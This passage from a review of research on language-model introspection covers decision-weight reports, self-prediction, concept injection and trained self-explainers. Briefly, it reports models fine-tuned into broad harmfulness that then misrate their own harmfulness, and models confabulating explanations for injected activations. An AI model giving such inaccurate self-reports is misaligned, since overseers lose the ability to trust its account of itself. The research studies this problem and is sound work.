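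Freedman and Toni also asked the same model, in a new conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The attribute that contributed most by these scores matched the regression 61.3% of the time. The models were therefore not clearly better at naming what drove a choice when they had just made it. This would be expected if they relied on general beliefs about which attributes matter. However, the regression only estimates what drove each choice, so some of the disagreements may be due to errors in the regression.

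### When models can choose but not report

OpenAI does not publish the weights of GPT-4o, so outside researchers can't look inside it for the source of its reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau repeated the experiment on the openly available Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to each layer. They left the original weights unchanged, so everything a model learned about the characters was in the adapter.

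The researchers measured how closely the choices matched the intended weights and how closely the reports matched the choices. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already correlated 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, even though the researchers had not trained the model on any reports in between.

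The early version of the model clearly had procedural knowledge without the matching declarative knowledge. It chose much as the characters would have but could barely report why. The same kind of training later taught it to report its reasons, so the gap does not seem to be a fixed limit of the model.

But the gap depended on whether the model wrote a chain of thought before answering. These reports came from a mode in which it answers immediately. When Atkinson and colleagues let it write a chain of thought first, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. The model might have used the chain of thought to imagine a few choices and infer the weights from them, although the researchers did not test this.

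Qwen3 models of all sizes eventually learned to choose well, but only the largest also learned to report accurately. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative scores, which means that their reports tended to contradict their choices, as if a model that chose quiet hotels for Prometheus reported that he liked noise. Reports with no useful information about the choices would have scored near zero. Reversing these models' reports would have made them more accurate than chance, so the models had apparently learned something relevant and expressed it wrongly. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation.

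The delay between learning to choose well and learning to report accurately does not appear in every model. In a repeat of the experiment with two of Google's Gemma 4 models, only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, both chose well and reported accurately. In some of its training runs, its choices and reports improved together, while in others its reports never became accurate.

### Where the preferences are stored

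To find out how the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model differed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from its 64 layers, one after another, and noted when the choices and reports stopped matching the intended weights. This happened five or six layers earlier in the version that reported accurately. The information about the characters' preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers during training.

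The adapter's location could matter. If the model uses its middle layers to put a preference into words, that process cannot use information that the adapter adds only in later layers. The same information could still affect the choice between A and B.

The researchers tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and had not learned to report accurately. When they trained adapters on only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate than when they also trained later layers. Adapters on fewer layers are also smaller, so the researchers also tried training only later layers. The reports were then either unrelated to the choices or negatively related to them. This is better evidence than comparing the two versions of the larger model, because the researchers controlled where the information could go and the accuracy of the reports changed as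 a result.

Atkinson and colleagues speculate that models can form two representations of a preference, one in early layers that supports accurate reports and one in later layers that misleads them. The smaller models may have scored negatively because they formed only the second.

### Whether choices and reports use the same weights

If a model's reports are grounded in the preferences that produce its choices, the same parts of the adapter should affect both its reports and its choices. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of small adapters. The adapters in each pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data. One was added to the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model and the other to the later version. All 64 resulting models chose well, but only those built on the later version reported accurately.

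The researchers then turned each small adapter on gradually and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once for choices and once for reports. If c is the list of contributions to choices and r the list of contributions to reports, the similarity is

similarity = (c · r) / (|c| |r|)

The score is 1 if the parts matter in the same proportions for reports and choices, and 0 if their importance for one is unrelated to their importance for the other. It averaged 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. The 38th layer was the most important for reports in both groups. For choices, the most important layer was the 38th in the accurate models and the 49th in the inaccurate ones.

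These contributions are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them by keeping only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switching off the rest, and running the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. Much of what the adapter contributed to the accurate models' reports therefore came from weights that also shaped their choices.

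One weakness is that every accurate model was built on the later version and every inaccurate one on the early version. The later version had also received more training, which might have made its tasks overlap more for reasons unrelated to how accurately it reported. Atkinson and colleagues therefore also compared characters within the early version, which reported some characters' preferences much more accurately than others'. Across 100 characters, similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.197, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

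The measure is also unreliable for judging a single model, because scores in the two groups overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model with accurate reports and a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which reports the right weights without drawing on the ones that produce its choices.

### Whether the model has only stored a fact about itself

The main objection to these experiments is that training could separately teach a model to choose in a certain way and to say that it does. After training on thousands of Macbeth's choices, it could store the fact "Macbeth likes high ceilings" and repeat it when asked. That fact would be declarative knowledge that happens to match the model's procedure.

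Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and do not claim that their models look inward. Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe the general problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. When an experimenter changes a model's internal state and the model's report changes to match, the intervention may have caused both changes without the state having any effect on the report. Morris and Plunkett quote Betley and colleagues, who also could not tell whether their models' reports came from introspection or from "two different effects of the same training data".

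Treutlein and colleagues' experiments with functions show that the first step of this account is possible, since their model turned isolated examples of a function into a definition it could state. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found something similar with arbitrary habits. After researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain prompts with randomly assigned words, it could predict those words when asked what its first word would be. According to the paper, the model had learned to associate the prompts with the words and used the same associations to answer questions about itself.

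Self-descriptions can also change more than behaviour does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models more harmful in general. On scales from 0 to 1, retraining them on correct answers lowered the average harmfulness of their behaviour from 0.71 to 0.43 and their ratings of their own harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14. The gap was largest for the two smaller models. If the ratings had depended on whatever still produced harmful answers, they should have stayed higher. But the researchers scored only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt, so the behavioural measure may have picked up tendencies too rare to affect a general self-rating.

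A simple mechanism could explain the cruder self-descriptions. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to make risky or safe choices often amounts to adding one fixed pattern to its activations. For a model trained to be safe, the words most closely associated with the pattern included "cautious" and "lowering". Adding such a pattern without any other fine-tuning also changed both the model's choices and its self-descriptions.

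Lindsey takes this as evidence that the self-descriptions come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. But a pattern for risk may equally make a model favour anything related to risk, including the word "risky" when asked to describe itself. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the patterns for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, and that adding one rarely produced the self-description associated with the other. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to have switched on a general ability in the models to describe themselves.

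This explanation does not extend easily to Plunkett and colleagues' results. Models already have a concept of risk, but they have no existing concept for the five weights that Macbeth gives to the attributes of a condo. A model would have to store hundreds of separate facts, some of them contrary to common sense. That is possible, but the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model shows that a model can learn to choose without learning such facts.

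The evidence that choices and reports use the same weights also counts against the idea that models keep completely separate records for the two. In a related experiment, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (*Introspective Coupling*, 2026) trained models to explain how hints affected their answers. When a model's behaviour drifted during training, its explanations usually matched the new behaviour better than the old behaviour described in its training data.

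However, shared weights are compatible with a stored fact. The model might retrieve "Macbeth likes high ceilings" whenever it chooses a condo for him, and again when someone asks about his preferences. This is close to the intellectualist view that Ryle attacked, and to Anderson's account of beginners, who look up an instruction each time they use it. The report would then be grounded in a state that also causes the choices, but the model would still not need to observe itself choosing.

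The model has no completed choice to observe when it reports its weights. The researchers ask for reports in separate conversations so that the model can't infer its weights from its earlier answers, and they tell it not to state a decision. It may choose silently before it reports, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. Singh and colleagues point out that the weights are stable traits, whereas a single answer comes from a particular computation. They add that anyone with enough of the model's choices can estimate the weights. Plunkett and colleagues did this with logistic regression, so the weights are not information that only the model has.

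The difference matters most when a model doesn't follow its usual decision rule. Suppose an unusual prompt makes Macbeth's model ignore ceiling height for one choice. The model would still report that high ceilings mattered if it relied on a stored fact, but not if it monitored its choice. Morris and Plunkett think that stored self-knowledge is likely to fail in unfamiliar situations because training cannot supply a correct fact for every situation.

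### Why weights are not steps

Even a perfect report of the weights would leave open how the model used them. In the example with two condos, one procedure is to work out that A scores 12 and B scores 8, and then compare the totals. Another is to take the differences first, giving −36 for floor area and 40 for ceiling height, and choose A because they add up to 4. The two procedures always agree, since

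(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂) − (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂)

A model could also start with the attribute that has the largest weight and stop once the remaining attributes could no longer change the result. Or it might combine many rough cues without calculating a sum, as some models seem to do in arithmetic. "Ceiling height mattered more than floor area" could be true in all of these cases, but "I added up the scores for each condo" would be true only if the model had calculated each condo's total.

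Atkinson and colleagues included only adapters whose choices correlated at least 0.9 with the intended weights, partly to make sure that the models' decision process was close to a weighted sum. However, this ensures only that the choices look like the results of a weighted sum. In Marr's terms, the researchers instilled a computation and left the algorithm to training. As with the two tests for divisibility by 9, correct outputs alone would not reveal which procedure the model had learned. To check a report of the steps, researchers would have to trace them inside the network.

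## Tests of whether reports draw on internal states

A model may report its preferences correctly by recalling a stored fact, so a correct report is weak evidence that it has access to its internal states. Researchers look for stronger evidence by comparing a model's reports about itself with those of outside observers, or by changing its activations and checking whether its reports reflect the change.

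### Reports that anyone could make

Comșa and Shanahan call a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They applied this definition to temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Gemini wrote a short sentence about elephants and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. High temperatures tend to produce odd sentences, so a model can answer correctly by reading its own sentence, and its answer still depends on the setting.

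Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could draw the same conclusion from the sentence. They compare the model to a person whose temperature an experimenter takes while the person is asleep. If the person wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly says "I have a fever", that isn't introspection.

One study asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or crazy sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models, and did not beat chance at either. The test was hard because the system applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities. The network could detect the setting only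 through the tokens the system picked.

Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which introspection must give information about internal states more reliably than any process that an outsider without special knowledge could run with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with enough computing power and access could find out a great deal about any network. To trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, researchers first had to train a substitute model with 30 million features. If Haiku could describe the same steps correctly in a short reply, it would pass the test even though outsiders can also discover them. An awkward consequence is that the result depends on the outsiders' methods. If someone invented a way to read the same information from the activations with little computation, Haiku would no longer count as introspecting,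 although nothing in it had changed.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, meaning the report depends on internal states in a way the input alone could not explain. The second is second-order computation, meaning the report comes from a representation about another state, such as "my answer was produced by guessing".

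Their example of a system that meets only the first condition is a simple rule:

if ‖h‖ > c, print "my activations were altered"

Here h is a list of activations, ‖h‖ is its overall size, and c is a fixed threshold. If tampering makes the activations larger, the rule will detect it reliably. The size of the activations doesn't appear in the prompt, so the rule has privileged access, and its reports are grounded. But the rule only connects a number to a sentence, and nothing in it represents the activations as activations.

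Singh and colleagues point to programming languages that support "reflection", which lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, as well as use the values themselves. MYCIN did something similar when it looked up the rule it was applying and translated it into English. Every language model uses its activations, but it is uncertain whether any model has descriptions of them.

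Singh and colleagues do not offer a direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. As evidence, they suggest looking for a representation of "my processing is abnormal" that responds to many kinds of abnormality and that the model uses for other purposes, such as hedging its answers. The representation should also be separable from simpler cues, such as activation size. If it tracked tampering, it would respond to tampering that left activation size unchanged, but not to large activations that occurred naturally.

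A user who wants to know how a model reached an answer may not need the report to involve second-order computation. If a fixed mechanism made the model write "I added the digits" whenever it had added them, and only then, the report would be true, grounded and useful. Second-order computation would matter more for unfamiliar procedures, for which training had not supplied such a mechanism.

Some experiments that seem to show introspection fail even the first condition. Li Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's own activations, showed the model some of the labels, and had it predict the rest, which it did better than chance. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did at least as well using only the initial encodings of the words, before any layer had processed them. The sentences described good and bad actions, and some of the original labels closely followed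 that distinction. When Singh and colleagues derived labels unrelated to this distinction, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label would.

They obtained a similar result for a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a true answer or a false one suggested in the prompt. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models. In one comparison it was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B. These controls show that the models could have succeeded without drawing on their activations, but don't prove that they did.

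*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) applied the same standard to whether models can control their activations. Models were told to repeat a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score that secretly depended on a pattern in their activations. Since the text stayed the same, a model could raise the score only by changing something internal. The effects were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

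### Predicting one's own answers

If a model has privileged access, it should be able to predict its own behaviour better than an observer with the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by asking a model what it would do. For example, they asked what the second character of its output would be if it had to continue the text "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". It had to answer immediately, without writing out the continuation.

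Before training on questions about their own behaviour, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same amount of data about the first, and tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on new kinds of task. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

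In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did not retrain it to predict its own behaviour. On questions where its behaviour had changed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a stored record of its earlier habits, it would have predicted the old behaviour more often than the new.

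A model could do all this by self-simulation, which Binder and colleagues themselves propose as a likely mechanism. It would compute "Fuji" internally, as it would when doing the task, and then take the second letter. Self-simulation would also explain why models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review or the main character of a story they would write, because such texts are too long to compute before answering. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but not that it involves second-order computation, because the model only does the original task and applies one more operation to the result.

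Self-simulation would not help a model report its method. A model that silently works out whether 4,374 is divisible by 9 can predict that it will say "yes", but the prediction is the same whether it added the digits or divided. Models also don't always predict their own behaviour better than other models do. When asked whether Llama would change its answer after a user said "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

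### A comparison with near-identical models

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each may learn its own behaviour more easily for reasons other than introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared models with closely related ones, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting weights. The study tested 21 openly available models without further training.

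The test used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and only one of which is grammatical, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The researchers measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gives the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Besides measuring a model's preferences between sentences directly, researchers asked it which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If the model can introspect, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a near-identical model.

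The models' stated preferences matched the direct preferences of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but there was no extra advantage when both came from the same model. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. The models usually identified the grammatical sentence whether their preferences were stated or measured directly, so they understood the questions, but their skill did not reliably inform what they said about it.

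The missing advantage is not conclusive, because a model that used its own probabilities to answer would also agree closely with a near-identical model, whose probabilities are nearly the same. Stronger evidence is that the match was weak even within one model, with correlations never above 0.25. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger proprietary models might do better.

### Newer tests of self-prediction

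Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found an advantage without any fine-tuning. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, which models do without a chain of thought:

- predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of their own reply
- predict what they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length
- identify which of five similar questions led to a given reply of theirs
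- write clues to a secret word for a new copy of themselves to guess.

On average, models predicted their own behaviour more accurately than other models did (p = 0.021). Llama 3.3 70B was the most accurate on the first two tasks, predicting its own word correctly 60.4% of the time, but was well behind the most accurate model on the third.

This comparison is weaker than Binder's because the observing models were not trained on the behaviour they predicted. Models can also succeed at some tasks without self-knowledge. For example, two copies of a model share the same word associations, so one can easily guess from the other's clues.

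The dilemmas raise a similar problem. When Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict what it would choose after long reasoning, its predictions were closer to those eventual choices than its immediate choices were. In Qwen3-32B, they traced part of this effect to attention spread more widely over the prompt, and suggest that the model was considering the dilemma more carefully. If so, it may have predicted its eventual choice that way, without learning anything about itself.

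Two other studies found no privileged access. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways in various tests. When they read a record of their past results, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a comparison like Binder's with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training each to judge claims about its own behaviour and about the other's. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. The advantage Binder found therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, and may be limited to short answers that a model can compute without writing out the steps.

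### Adding a concept to the activations

To inject a concept, Lindsey obtained a pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then added the pattern to one layer while the model was answering a different question:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activations, v is the pattern, and α sets its strength. The prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

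Besides accuracy and grounding, Lindsey requires an introspective report to meet two further criteria:

- Internality. The state influences the description inside the network, and not through text the model has already written. Judging one's temperature from one's own sentence fails this criterion.
- Metacognitive representation. The model registers a fact about its state before putting it into words. If a pattern for "love" makes a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love", it may have recognised nothing until the word appeared.

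Jack Lindsey's "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" tests for accuracy, grounding and internality, but has only indirect evidence for metacognitive representation, which is close to second-order computation. He argues that an impulse to say "bread" would not by itself make a model answer "yes" when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before naming it, named it correctly and gave a coherent reply. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the layer and injection strength that worked best. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injected patterns also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked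 that the ocean was calm.

The results depended heavily on explaining the experiment to the model. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injecting concepts raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can report how an output arose. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later said it was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. This shows that a model's account of its output can depend on activations from before the reply.

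The model's report was also false, since Lindsey had supplied the word. The model accepted an output it had not chosen, much like the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen. A simpler explanation is that the injected pattern made "bread" seem to fit the conversation, so the model no longer rejected the word.

### Unusual prompts and wrong guesses

In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also made the model's state unusual. Singh and colleagues separated the two by using prompts such as "You are obsessed with sushi", which push a model towards a concept without an injection. When Gemma 3 27B could report only an injection or nothing, it reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with a real one and 48.5% of trials with an obsessive prompt. It never did so in ordinary trials.

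Those two options gave the model no way to report that the prompt was odd, so Singh and colleagues added a third, manipulation through the prompt. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers to one wording of the question.

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

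After a real injection, the model named each of the two kinds of interference almost equally often. It reported an injection more often after a real one than after an obsessive prompt, so it could distinguish them to some extent, but with another wording it performed near chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that models may be reacting to anything irregular. They don't rule out introspection, since a system could monitor its own thoughts without knowing where they came from.

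Lindsey's own results offer a partial reply. Claude models could both name an injected word and copy out the sentence they were reading when he injected it, so they did not simply confuse the two. However, each question specified whether to report a thought or the text, so the models didn't have to work out the source themselves. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) uses a stricter measure for models that process images. A model must say that something was injected, name it as a thought, and not claim to see it in the picture.

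In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested whether models that detect an injected concept can also identify it. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials but identified the concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Its wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial information about the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

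Even when a model names the injected concept correctly, it may not have recognized it, because injecting a pattern for "bread" makes the model more likely to write "bread". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before the model began its reply, it named the concept much less often. They compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. They think the models do detect that something is unusual, then make up what it is.

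Their checks for a general tendency to say "yes" were also stricter than Lindsey's. At many layers, an injection made Qwen about as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where that problem was small, a strong injection led it to report, 29% of the time, that it felt as though it had hands. At that layer it detected injections more often than it made such false claims, so the bias cannot account for all of the detections, but the raw detection rates overstate how often the model noticed an injection.

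### How one model detects an injection

Uzay Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37. They describe the process in three stages:

1. The injected pattern activates many features in the layers just after it. Each is weak evidence that something has changed. Some respond to particular concepts, while others normally respond to things like interjections in informal text.
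2. Together, these features suppress a smaller set of later features, the "gates", which normally push the model to answer "No".
3. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "Yes".

Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1% when the 200 strongest gates were reset to their normal values during an injection. In trials without an injection, setting the gates to the values they take during an injection made the model report one up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept depended largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's findings.

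The absence of false alarms also depends on training. Before Gemma was trained to act as an assistant, it reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, gave different reports in trials with and without an injection only after developers had trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. Some of this later training also seems to suppress the ability to detect injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

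This is good evidence that some reports of injections have an internal cause, and one more complex than a single pattern that favours "Yes". It doesn't establish second-order computation, because many weak detectors that together switch off a default answer could be an elaborate version of the threshold rule. To show more, researchers would need evidence that Gemma also uses the same signal for something else, such as setting its confidence in its own answer.

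### Why detection is not a report of steps

None of these experiments shows that a model can report the steps it took to produce an answer. Binder's models predicted their own outputs, and Lindsey's detected a pattern that had no role in solving a problem. The mechanism in Gemma responds when the model's activations depart from normal, so it would have nothing to detect if Gemma added the digits of 4,374 in its usual way.

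Researchers could adapt concept injection to intermediate results. For example, they might copy the pattern for a digit sum of 19 into a run on 4,374, whose digits sum to 18, and ask the model what the digits added up to. An answer of 19 would show that the altered value had reached the report. But the model might just be using that value to answer an arithmetic question, much as it can predict its own output by computing it.

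To test whether a model can report the steps it used, researchers would need a model that can check divisibility either by adding digits or by dividing. They would also need to switch its method inside the network without changing the prompt or the answer. If the model's report changed with the method, an observer who saw only the prompt and answer could not have given the same report. The switch would also have to avoid activating patterns that represent the words "add the digits", since these could make the model write that it had added them even if it had divided.

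## Models trained to describe their own computations

When Claude 3.5 Haiku reported carrying the 1, it was probably imitating people's explanations of addition, because nothing in its training compared such statements with what the network computed. If researchers can measure a fact about a model's computation, they can add that comparison by fine-tuning the model to state the fact. They can then test whether the model also states such facts correctly about computations absent from its training.

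The main difficulty in training models to describe their own computations is finding correct answers to train on, because these have to come from what researchers know about the model itself. Plunkett and colleagues trained models on correct reports of their decision weights. Other researchers have used the results of experiments on activations, attempts to rebuild an activation from its description, and the model's answers to altered questions.

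### Predicting the results of experiments on a network

Belinda Li and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned "explainer" models to answer three questions about a "target" model:

- What does a feature respond to? A feature here is a direction in the space of activations. If it is strongly active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the correct answer might be "city names".
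- What changes when someone swaps an activation? The correct answers come from activation patching, such as copying an activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into one on "Paris is the capital of" and recording whether "France" changes to "Italy".
- Which words in the input matter? The researchers add a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and record whether the target would answer differently without it.

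Training minimises the same loss for all three:

loss = −E[log p(e | q)]

Here q is a question about the target, e is the answer found by experiment, p is the probability the explainer assigns to that answer, and E is the average over questions. An explainer that assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that question, and one that assigns it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. A humanlike explanation lowers the loss only if it matches the experimental result.

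For the question about features, the researchers inserted the feature's direction into the explainer's input in place of a word's encoding. The correct descriptions came from Neuronpedia. They held back 1,550 features for testing, and another language model scored each new description against Neuronpedia's. They also tested whole activations, which the explainers were not trained on. For these, a "simulator" model, given only the description, predicted where in a text the pattern would be active. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the pattern's actual activity. The table shows both scores, multiplied by 100, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target.

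| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar feature in the training data and repeats its description. The trained explainers beat it on new features, so they had learned more than a list of labels. The untrained method, SelfIE, inserts the pattern into the original model and asks that model what the pattern means. Compared with SelfIE, training almost doubled the score for features but raised it by only about six points for whole activations.

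The explainers can only be as good as the labels they learn from. When Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they attributed over 40% of the failures to poor labels. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", and the trained explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the feature's official label was about computational terms.

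### Self-access or similar representations

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than Qwen3-8B explained it, and Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. But an earlier version of Llama and a version trained to follow instructions described Llama-3.1-8B's features at least as well as it did. Every explainer also received the same pattern as input. The explainers differed in how easily they could interpret it, which depends on how similar their representations are to Llama-3.1-8B's.

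Results from a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, also support this. Its activations are longer lists of numbers, so the researchers had to add a learned translation from the target's activations to its own. The larger model scored 63.9 on new features when the translation started out random, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the translation to match the two models' activations on ordinary text. Making the representations more alike removed most of the larger model's disadvantage, though it still did much worse than the target on whole activations.

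The models differed more on the other two questions. For these questions, the target was Qwen3-8B, and the table shows how often the explainer's whole answer was correct.

| Explainer | Swapped activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint mattered in about half of them. Training taught it to report this influence. Its advantage over Llama could again come from similarity, since the comparison included no other model closely related to Qwen3-8B. It could also come from self-simulation, as in Binder's experiments, because a trained copy of Qwen3-8B can silently work out how the original would answer without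 the hint.

Li and colleagues trained a copy of the target model to describe the original, which they left unchanged, so strictly speaking none of these models described itself. They chose this design because they wanted to explain existing models, but training may have changed the copy's own behaviour so that it no longer matched its descriptions. Guo, Ruis and colleagues addressed this problem, finding that when a model's own use of hints changed, its explanations usually changed to match.

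The advantage has practical value even if similarity explains all of it. After training on 0.8% of the available features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score for describing new features, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B.

### Turning activations into text and back

A feature's label comes from looking at the texts that activate it, but most activations have no label. Anthropic acknowledges that since no one knows what an activation encodes, no one can directly check whether a description of it is accurate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get round this by rewarding descriptions from which a network can rebuild the activation. Their method uses two modified copies of the model:

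1. The researchers record an activation h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of it.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that bring ĥ close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error.

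The measure of success is the share of variance recovered:

share recovered = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many activations. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared error is 0.15 and the activations' average squared distance from h̄ is 0.5, the score is 0.7. For three Claude models, the scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

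This objective alone doesn't make the descriptions readable, and in early experiments some verbalisers produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started by fine-tuning both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the text leading up to each activation and imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This stage alone recovered 30–40% of the variance. A penalty then discouraged the verbaliser from departing too far from the style of the summaries. Imitation still shapes the descriptions, because the verbaliser learned its vocabulary from another model's guesses.

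### Checking the descriptions by intervention

One test used a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to end the next one with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation:

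h′ = h + α‖h‖ · (ĥₑ − ĥₒ) / ‖ĥₑ − ĥₒ‖

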